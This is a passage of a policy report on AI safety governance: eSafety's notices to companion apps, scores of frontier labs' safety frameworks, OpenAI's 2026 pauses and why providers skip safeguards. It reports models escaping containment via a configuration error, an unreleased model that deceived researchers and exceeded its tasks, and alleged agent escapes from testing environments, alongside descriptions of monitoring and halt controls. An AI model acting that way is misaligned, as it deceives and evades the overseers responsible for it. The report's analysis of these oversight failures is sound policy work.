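Character.AI's measures are more informative than a single error rate, but eSafety published no values for them. Chai called its error rate "low", which could mean one mistake in a hundred or one in a million. Nomi said that in some cases it verified its tools by red-teaming instead, which can't establish their error rates.

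### How far to trust the answers

eSafety didn't test any of the apps to verify what the companies told it. False answers carry a legal risk, but companies have given poor ones before. eSafety found that X Corp., for example, had replied inaccurately and incompletely to a 2023 notice about online hate.

The companies' admissions are easier to believe than their claims. Chub AI had little reason to invent a failure to check outputs, and none of the four named a framework, though doing so would probably have made them look better. Character.AI's claim that it checked and red-teamed every relevant model would need test records to support it. The real gap between the best and worst of the four could therefore be smaller than the reported one.

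The timing may also have made the results look better than usual. According to eSafety's *Meeting with Character.AI* (2025), the regulator sent the company a draft notice, with the questions it was likely to face, before a meeting planned for 23 September 2025. The period Character.AI had to report on ended a week after that date, so the company could have made last-minute improvements, although there is no evidence that it did. The period also lasted only three months, which is too short to show whether a company tests consistently.

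Four companion apps also can't represent all providers of generative AI, or even all the chatbots that children confide in. In eSafety's survey, 79% of children had used an AI companion or assistant, and 54% of those had used one for "companion-type purposes", such as talking about their feelings or getting health advice. That is about 43% of all the children surveyed, but only 8% had ever used a companion app. Most of the 43% must therefore have used general assistants, whose providers eSafety didn't question.

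### What changed afterwards

Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025, while eSafety was discussing the company's child protections with it and before the formal notice arrived. eSafety sent the notice anyway because the process had already begun and Chub AI might return. Chub AI said it had blocked explicit companions for Australian users from July, but people who searched for some of them saw an instruction to "use a VPN", software that can hide a user's location. A VPN may also let Australians keep using Chub AI, since the company withdrew by blocking Australian internet addresses.

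Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed the chat function for under-18s. This is a much stronger measure than filtering their conversations, if the age checks work. The company also said it was developing sentiment analysis.

Chai stopped offering free chats in Australia, so people now need a subscription. This will probably keep out many children, but it doesn't check users' ages. Chai also upgraded its system for user reports and began redirecting some harmful prompts in real time.

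Nomi promised the office of eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant that it would add further age checks, and it improved its detection of self-harm and child abuse material. It also gave every companion a hidden instruction to reject child abuse material and not to encourage self-harm. Such an instruction is easy to add, but a model may not follow it, so Nomi still needs to check the outputs.

The notices only partly explain these changes. Chai told eSafety that free access had ended as of 8 March 2026, the day before enforceable rules on age-restricted material took effect for companion chatbots. Character.AI also faced an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission and two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. But the notices gave eSafety a reason to raise specific gaps with each company, and several of the changes address those gaps. None of the changes eSafety listed involved adopting a safety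 framework.

eSafety's next one-off notices, in April 2026, went to the companies behind four gaming services: Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam. This was a change from what some had expected. An October 2025 article from AMI, a marketing organisation, had suggested that X, Meta and possibly OpenAI would face similar scrutiny later that year. In its April briefing, eSafety left open the possibility of sending notices to more AI companies.

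eSafety had already tried to question one of the larger companies. An earlier notice asked X how it prevented its chatbot, Grok, from producing material that promotes terrorism. X challenged the notice before the Administrative Review Tribunal, which sent the decision back to eSafety.

When Grok came up again, eSafety used its power to investigate instead of issuing a transparency notice. It had seen reports of people using Grok to make sexualised or exploitative images rise from almost none to several within a couple of weeks. In January 2026 it began investigating whether Grok's provider, xAI, was complying with Australia's enforceable standard on child abuse material, according to eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026). It sought information from both xAI and X. An investigation can lead to penalties for the safety failures themselves, which a transparency notice can't. But eSafety doesn't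 comment on ongoing investigations, so the public may learn less about how xAI tests its models than it learned about Nomi, a company with seven employees.

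## Do the largest developers follow the frameworks they publish?

None of the four companion apps named a safety framework, but most of the largest developers have published one online. This alone proves little, because a company can write a framework that commits it to almost nothing, or make firm promises and then break them.

### Who has a framework, and who has signed the EU's Code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Most of these 13 probably have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, so their signatures don't mean they have a frontier safety framework.

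xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Since this is the chapter that requires a framework, xAI has accepted the same terms as OpenAI for severe risks. It must still meet the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright, and has to find another adequate way to show that it does.

Meta, NVIDIA, G42, Naver and Magic have published frameworks but haven't signed the Code. Mistral signed it but had published no framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on nine developers. Not publishing isn't necessarily a breach, because the Code requires developers to give a full copy only to the AI Office. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had neither signed the Code nor published a framework.

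OpenAI has two frameworks. In May 2026, it announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code (OpenAI, 2026). This document mainly covers models that the company has released to outsiders. The older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach, and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI says that it follows its framework, it could therefore mean either one.

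### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, examined what twelve of these documents commit companies to. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and turned it into 65 criteria, in four groups that count equally:

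- identifying risks
- analysing risks and deciding how much to accept
- treating risks, for example with security and filters
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks

The researchers scored each company on every criterion, from 0% if its framework didn't mention the subject to 100% if the framework dealt with the subject as well as possible. Firm commitments ("we will") earned more than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

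Take Meta's risk tolerance, which is the most risk the company is willing to accept. Three criteria count equally here:

- Meta got 75% for describing its tolerance in words. It names the outcomes it must prevent for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from scams.
- It got 10% for attaching probabilities to those descriptions, because it only expressed a hope that its approach would encourage research on measuring risk.
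- It got 0% for putting numbers on both severity and probability. So did the other eleven companies.

The average is 28%. To earn full marks on the last point, Meta would need to set a limit, such as a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. An outsider could then compare that limit with an estimate of the real risk.

These three criteria together make up 7% of the total score. If Meta had scored 100% on all of them, its overall score would have risen from 21% to about 26%. A company can therefore lack a measurable limit on risk, arguably the core of a framework, and lose only a few points.

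Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. They don't measure what share of the danger a company has dealt with.

It is more revealing to compare the companies with one another. Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and combined them. The result was 51%, almost three times the median. A company could reach it on paper without inventing anything:

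- G42 has a committee of senior managers for AI risk.
- Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy.
- OpenAI has a standing group of safety advisers.
- Amazon describes its security in detail, down to the encryption standards.
- Naver promises to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.

The gap was widest in governance, where the combined score was 75% and the median 20%. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could copy these arrangements fairly easily. In risk analysis, even the combined score was only 28%. Companies have less to copy there because nobody has a good way to calculate the risk from a frontier model yet.

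The 51% may still overstate what a leading developer would promise, because on 24 of the 65 criteria the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered the leaders in AI capability. A company can more easily promise to stop at a dangerous threshold if its models are far from reaching it.

### Promises that leave room to manoeuvre

Many of the commitments are hard to break because they leave so much to the company's judgement. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it considered the risks "material and unjustifiable". xAI could keep the system running in almost any circumstances without breaking this commitment.

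Even a firmer promise depends on who decides whether its conditions have been met. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say.

Some companies also measure their own risk against their competitors'. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a particular threat. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, though it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

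If a rival of Alder, the invented developer, released a hacking model with poor filters, Alder could argue that its own model adds little danger and weaken its filters too. A third company could then use both as justification for doing the same. Standards would fall without any company breaking its framework. But if developers had to keep strict safeguards regardless of what rivals did, they may lose customers to a company with weaker ones, while the dangerous ability remains available.

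The frameworks also leave much of the detail for later. OpenAI described the security it would need for a model at its High threshold, but said much less about the more dangerous Critical threshold. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to models that might undermine human control. Across the twelve companies, the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

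No company set a numerical limit on how often its safeguards against misuse could fail, so none of the twelve frameworks would show whether Alder's one successful attack in 300 was acceptable. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, either.

A framework that leaves the difficult questions open is mostly useful to the company's own staff, who can go on developing it, and gives a regulator much less to enforce. The defence for leaving them open is that methods change quickly, which is also the defence for the discretion in the EU's Code.

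### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on more than their frameworks. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including test results, current harms and protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

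Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The table sets the index beside the SaferAI scores and the Commission's list:

| Company | Signed the EU Code? | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Index grade for frameworks | Overall index grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | No | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
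| Meta | No | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | One chapter | 16% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | No | 16% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Magic | No | 11% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Naver | No | 10% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | Not graded | Not graded |
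| Z.ai | No | No framework to score | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | No | No framework to score | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No framework to score | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No framework to score | F | F |

Whether a company signed the Code is a poor guide to its other results in the table. Cohere and Mistral signed but came last in their respective rankings. G42 and Meta did better than several signatories without having signed.

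Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, but below it in the index. The researchers read only the frameworks, and Meta's gave more detail on how its models could cause harm. The index also covers research, transparency and conduct.

Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave it 2.10, using a different set of indicators.

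The 2026 index's findings on the frameworks themselves largely match those of the SaferAI study. Leading developers had published fuller documents as legal deadlines approached, but these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could stop a release against executives' wishes. At xAI, crossing a threshold triggered no particular decision about release.

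### What OpenAI did in 2026

One of the more demanding promises in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is to have safeguards for a model at the Critical threshold even while the company is still developing it. OpenAI had to apply this promise in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, "may meet" that threshold for cybersecurity. The framework had committed the company to a pause at this point, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stopped parts of its development for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety.

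This is probably the best evidence so far that a frontier framework can change what a developer does. The company had written the rule in advance and acted before it was sure that the model had crossed the threshold.

However, OpenAI might have paused even without a framework. In July, a security incident during an evaluation of its models had affected Hugging Face. OpenAI told reporters that the incident had made its new safeguards more urgent, though they weren't a direct reaction to it. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough to continue.

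The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed a containment failure within about a month of the August announcement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it investigated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the company's account of its safeguards.

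OpenAI now requires a safety review each time a model moves to a new stage:

| Stage | What OpenAI says it does |
|---|---|
| Research | Trains models without live internet access, monitors everything they do, and has teams of models try to escape |
| Use by employees | First tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Public release | Runs further tests, examines alerts from internal use, and has outsiders test its most capable models |

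During research, a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and it cuts off the most capable research models if the system itself fails. These commitments are more specific than most in the twelve frameworks, and somebody could check them. They are also expensive. OpenAI expects its new monitoring to use about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

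OpenAI's plans for safety cases are less definite. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI was still working on a framework for full safety cases.

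On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected the model to work much better without human help, so it probably gave something up by shelving it.

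Nomi had also held back models that failed a test. In both cases, outsiders can see that a test result stopped a release, but not whether the company had set the pass mark beforehand. The timing is harder to judge for GPT-6.1 Astra than for the August pause, because the twelve frameworks have much clearer thresholds for dangerous abilities than for deception.

Reaching a risk threshold doesn't rule out a release. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, has a Critical rating for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI's framework allows such a release if the company has "sufficiently" minimised the risks, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

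That same month, California sued OpenAI, alleging that AI agents escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed similar incidents, in which models gained access to real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### Broken and rewritten promises

xAI provides the clearest example of a broken promise. Its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card. Grok 4's results on cyber tests also exceeded thresholds in xAI's earlier draft framework. The final version, published the next month, no longer contained those thresholds.

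xAI loosened other commitments at the same time. In February 2025 it had promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards, and that it would notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. By August it had dropped the promise of outside tests and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement.

Google DeepMind's revision loosened its framework in some ways and strengthened it in others. In the second version, one threshold for models that speed up AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The third version mentions only "historical rates". The company also removed the names of the three councils that oversaw the framework, and allowed itself to consider competitors' risks when deciding on a release. The framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and risks from models that only its staff use, which the Future of Life Institute counts as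 progress.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. It published a long explanation, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. A public explanation lets outsiders judge whether a company changed its commitments because it learned something or because they were inconvenient. The index's reviewers still urged Anthropic to restore the commitment.

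The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic carried on. It argued that its safeguards prevented misbehaviour that might require a pause, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Whether or not that argument is right, Anthropic no longer promised to pause on its own, so it could not break that promise by continuing. A developer can comply fully with its framework by relaxing it in time, so its compliance record means little unless readers also know how the framework was revised.

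OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

### Objections to the scores

Stelling and colleagues largely concede the objection that grading a company's documents reveals nothing about its conduct. Their method will underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that writes well. They also checked whether a framework contained a threshold, but not whether the threshold was low enough to catch a dangerous model in time.

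In July the index listed OpenAI among the companies that had weakened their pledges to pause, and by October OpenAI had paused twice. The reviewers may have been right about the pledge, since a weaker one can still require a pause at the highest threshold. But anyone using the list to predict OpenAI's actions that summer would probably have guessed wrong.

The AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. However, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index can't certify that a model is safe. It also relies mostly on public information and evidence from the companies themselves.

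Scores for framework documents are still useful for the narrower purpose of judging how far outsiders could show that a company broke its commitments. If a framework says "as appropriate", nobody outside the company can show a breach. The SaferAI study measures how far a framework would let them do so, and a low score is a weakness even if the company behaves well.

Another objection is that some graders want stricter rules and have a reason to mark harshly. The Future of Life Institute openly aims to create "reputational pressure" on companies. One of its reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Another, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous". SaferAI disclosed a different conflict of interest in its study. It had helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third.

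OpenAI also calls for mandatory national safety requirements, so support for regulation separates the graders from the companies less clearly than the objection assumes. A better response is to check the grading. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so a company that feels unfairly treated can dispute a particular sentence. The index is harder to check because the institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, and reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers who campaign gave lower grades than the others.

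Both groups put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and both put xAI last among the five developers they both ranked. This agreement makes it less likely that either ranking is arbitrary. It doesn't show that a C+ is the right grade for Anthropic, because a more lenient panel could have produced the same order with higher marks.

### Whether frameworks reduce harm

There is very little evidence on whether applying a framework reduces harm. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap between the median and the best practice could make AI considerably safer, but they assume, and did not test, that better frameworks go with lower risk. Nobody appears to have compared the harm caused by developers with strong frameworks with the harm caused by those with weak ones.

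Comparing catastrophe rates at developers with good and poor frameworks would be difficult because the harms that the frameworks cover are so rare. Suppose that a good framework halves a developer's annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, which would be an enormous benefit. If researchers followed six developers with good frameworks and six with poor ones for five years, each group would have 30 company-years. The chance of no catastrophe would be 0.99³⁰, or 74%, in the first group and 0.98³⁰, or 55%, in the second. There would therefore be about a 40% chance that neither group had one, in which case the study would find no difference. A single catastrophe in either group wouldn't prove much either.

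The events at OpenAI provide weaker, indirect evidence. Its monitors caught a model that had reached the internet, and testing led it to withhold a deceptive model from the public. Both steps probably prevented some harm, but no one knows how much, or whether OpenAI would have taken them without a framework.

Researchers could learn more from failures that happen often enough to count, such as escapes from test environments or successful attacks on filters. But these counts depend on how hard a company looks for failures. OpenAI now monitors everything its most capable research models do, so it may well record more escapes than a developer with worse containment and hardly any monitoring.

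## Why do providers leave listed measures unused?

Companion apps and frontier developers make up a small part of the AI economy. Far more companies simply use AI in their work, and surveys of their staff give some idea of how common formal AI governance is and what hinders it.

### What ordinary companies report

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and risk professionals, polled more than 3,400 of them for its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*. BriefGlance's summary of the 2026 results, *AI Adoption Surges, But ROI and Governance Lag in 2026 ISACA Survey*, reports that 38% of organisations had a formal AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, and 25% had no active policy.

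A policy covers much less than a framework and may only tell staff which chatbots they can use. ISACA reported that only 32% of respondents believed they could halt an AI system within an hour, and 43% had high confidence that they could investigate a serious incident and explain it to their leaders or a regulator. A company that had worked through NIST's govern function would have settled how to do both in advance.

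Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026) was smaller but covered frameworks more directly. It surveyed 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit about their organisations' use of AI. More than 83% reported using AI tools, but only about 25%, or about 48 people, had put a "strong governance framework" in place, and what counts as strong is partly a matter of opinion. Respondents had trouble with poor data, a lack of expertise and employees who used AI without supervision. Executives were also introducing AI faster than compliance teams could keep up.

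Companies may overestimate how much they have done. Schellman (2026) surveyed 525 professionals in the US and found that 74% considered their organisation ready for an AI audit, while it judged only 27% to be ready. By its standard, at least three in five of the confident respondents were wrong. But Schellman sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared. Its judgement also seems to rest on survey answers, not on audits.

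Hyperproof, another compliance company, gives a more optimistic account in *GRC Teams Scale AI Governance*. It found enough use of ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework to suggest that many organisations were putting them into practice.

All these figures probably overstate how common formal governance is among companies, because the respondents work in compliance, audit or security. A firm like Nomi, with seven employees and nobody dedicated to safety, is unlikely to appear in such a survey. Most respondents' organisations also use AI without offering a generative model to the public. The surveys therefore show that formal governance is patchy even where someone is responsible for it, but they can't show how many providers use a framework.

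### Cost and skill

eSafety accepts that small providers may lack the skills, budget or staff to red-team every model. This fits the four companion apps, since only the two with dedicated safety staff reported testing all their models.

Staffing doesn't explain the missing frameworks nearly as well. Character.AI had by far the largest safety team and still named no framework.

The likely costs also suggest that money is not the main obstacle. Suppose that Harbour, the invented companion app, spends ten person-days red-teaming each of its six models every quarter. That takes 240 person-days a year, more than one full-time employee. Listing the models, naming the person who can withdraw one and writing down an error limit might take two weeks, plus a day a month to keep the records current, or 22 days in the first year. A poor company limited mainly by money would do the cheap paperwork and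 skip the expensive tests, but all four companion apps reported doing the tests and skipping the paperwork.

This argument has two problems. The companies' tests may have been much cheaper than Harbour's, because an engineer can red-team a chatbot in an afternoon. A full framework also costs more than a few basic records, especially if Harbour wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

A shortage of skill explains the unused measures better than a shortage of money. People who build chatbots usually know how to attack one, but they may never have written a risk assessment. In the Compliance Week survey, even organisations with a compliance leader had trouble finding expertise.

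### Measures written for someone else's product

Some measures don't suit a small provider. Harbour has no use for a plan about biological weapons, and it can't check the data that a stranger used to train Model 5.

The companion apps Nomi and Chub AI had the same difficulty. Someone else had already trained their models, so advice about collecting clean training data came too late. Nomi could tell eSafety only about its fine-tuning data. Chub AI also answered only for fine-tuning, and said it had added no new data since 2023.

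Measures can also fit a provider poorly because they are worded generally. A bank can ask its risk department to work out what NIST's subcategories mean for its products, but at Harbour the founder would have to do this between other tasks.

However, a small provider can still carry out most of Safety by Design, which eSafety meant for online services of every size.

Character.AI's case is the strongest evidence that poor fit is not the main explanation. A third of its models were proprietary, and it used tools to look for harmful material in the training data of 79% of those models. It could have applied measures at almost every stage of a model's life, from training to user reports, but it named no framework either.

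### When the test could be a crime

If a tester asks an image model for child sexual abuse material and the model produces it, the tester may have committed a crime, a problem that doesn't arise in testing for self-harm.

UK law prohibits making, possessing or distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse images, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026). The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that this leaves companies "legally blocked" from testing what their models can produce, or at significant legal risk if they try. Developers therefore can't find out when a safeguard fails or whether a fix has worked.

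The need for such tests has grown quickly. According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. That was an increase of 26,385%, which implies about 13 the year before.

Section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister create a legal defence for government-authorised testers. They could examine whether someone built or adapted a system to produce prohibited material, or whether a system can produce it at all. The defence could cover child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. According to Lord Hanson, the minister who proposed the change, it could also cover tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming children (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, 2025).

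Authorisation would come with conditions, and the government could suspend or withdraw it. Testers might have to pay fees to cover the scheme's costs. A tester who broke the conditions could face a criminal fine. The Home Office considered this necessary because the material is so sensitive and the underlying offences so serious.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect anyone yet. Ministers must first draft regulations, both Houses of Parliament must approve them, and the government must then authorise each tester. Ministers don't appear to have made any regulations. Until they do, a company that runs these tests in the UK faces much the same legal risk as before.

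The Act also makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply an AI model built or adapted to produce child abuse images. This offence had not taken effect by late August 2026. Ofcom and people who assist it will have their own defence. Companies that want to examine such a model will have to rely on the new regulations or prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

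In Australia, the legal definition of child sexual exploitation and abuse material includes AI-generated material, according to eSafety. It covers text as well as images and video, so a chatbot that writes an abusive story during a test could create a legal problem. In the US, providers must report child sexual abuse material to the missing-children centre NCMEC as soon as they find it on their services. Neither rule gives a tester permission to generate the material. A company in either country should take legal advice before running any test that would produce such material if the model failed.

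The law is a good explanation for why tests for child abuse material are missing, but it doesn't explain almost every other unused measure well. Chub AI, for example, faced no such legal barrier to checking prompts for self-harm. Legal risk hasn't stopped all testing for child abuse material either, since Nomi reported doing some with thousands of beta testers.

Companies can also learn a lot without generating anything illegal. Harbour could disconnect its models and run suspicious prompts through the input filter alone. It could also check what data the developer used to train an image model. eSafety warns that a model trained on both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce abuse material, even if the training data contained none. Harbour could treat any such model as dangerous and leave it out of the app.

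If anything, the legal problem is a reason to adopt a framework. Under NIST's framework, Harbour would record that it can't lawfully run the obvious test and describe what it does instead.

### Rivalry and antitrust law

Safety work can delay a launch while a competitor goes ahead. Experts told Ofcom that some companies skip repairs in their hurry to release a model. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

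If all the companies agreed to wait, none would lose customers by waiting. But US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, especially agreements to supply less than they otherwise would. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on these grounds (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

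The plaintiffs say that most of the coordination happened in public on 12 September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies said they agreed the same day. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. These are allegations, and public agreement with an essay may fall well short of an illegal deal.

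The suit is about the pace of development, whereas much safety cooperation is about methods. If Alder, the invented frontier developer, shares a new hacking test with a rival, both can find dangerous abilities sooner, and each still decides for itself when to release. If they also agree that neither will release a model before January, that agreement carries far more legal risk because customers lose a choice they would otherwise have had.

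Companies may avoid both kinds if they can't tell them apart. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that this uncertainty is dangerous in an industry that already has reasons to cut corners. It recommends that Congress protect safety collaboration by law, perhaps with an exemption like the existing one for sharing cybersecurity information. Alternatively, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which means weighing its benefits against any harm to competition.

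The two agencies published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000. They withdrew the guidelines in the last weeks of the previous administration without replacing them, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), which campaigns for free markets. The agencies have since asked for comments on possible new guidance, and CEI urged them to cover AI safety and security.

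An antitrust exemption looks less likely than guidance. Some senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate in this way. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

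Not all antitrust lawyers think an exemption is necessary. Most expert contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that frontier companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety that offer different degrees of protection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said there was no need to wait for an exemption. Three days before the suit, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already cooperating.

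Antitrust law doesn't prevent a company from adopting NIST's framework or testing its own models. The dispute also began a year after the period eSafety asked the companion app providers about, so it can't explain their answers. Rivalry better explains why several frontier developers have weakened their promises to pause.

### Overlapping lists that keep changing

A provider that wants to adopt a framework has to choose among several that largely overlap, and the one it picks may soon change. China's standards committee replaced version 1.0 of its framework after a year, NIST is revising its own, and Australia's new Digital Duty of Care Act supersedes the industry codes that companion apps had to start following only in March 2026. A small company might reasonably wait until the rules stop changing.

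Earlier work can remain useful after a framework is revised, which weakens the case for waiting. Most of Harbour's records would still be usable, and because frameworks overlap, adopting a second takes less work than adopting the first. Some documents, such as ISO/IEC 42001, have also been stable.

None of the four companion apps picked any framework, which suggests that confusion over which one to choose isn't the main problem. If it were, some companies would probably have picked different frameworks, or picked one and applied it badly.

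### Doubts about paperwork

The founder of a small company may believe that time spent keeping records would be better spent improving filters. This view is reasonable, since there is very little evidence that applying a framework reduces harm. Schellman's figures also lend it some support, because they suggest that many companies feel well governed without having done much of the work of governance.

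Some paperwork can reveal problems that testing can't. Red-teaming won't show that nobody has the authority to switch off a model outside working hours. A list of models would also show which ones nobody had tested, a gap that both Nomi and Chub AI had.

If Chub AI had required someone to record a decision about every red-teaming finding, it could at least have shown why the testing led to no changes. A founder who distrusts paperwork could adopt only that rule.

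It isn't clear how many companies hold this view. eSafety asked the providers of the companion apps which frameworks they used, but its findings don't give any provider's reasons for using none.

### Why companies test without a framework

All four companion apps did some red-teaming, but none named a framework, and any good explanation has to account for both facts. Legal risk would produce the opposite pattern, since it discourages certain tests but not written policies. Competition would too, because a company in a hurry would sooner cut a month of testing than a document that delays nothing.

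A lack of governance skills, poor fit, overlapping lists and doubts about paperwork can each explain why providers test their systems without a framework. A lack of skills probably matters most for small providers. It makes the other three problems worse, because someone with experience could quickly discard the measures that don't fit and see how much the lists have in common. A lack of skills is a less convincing explanation for Character.AI, which had a sizeable safety team. The company may have thought its own practices were good enough, as its claim to follow the frameworks' "underlying principles" suggests.

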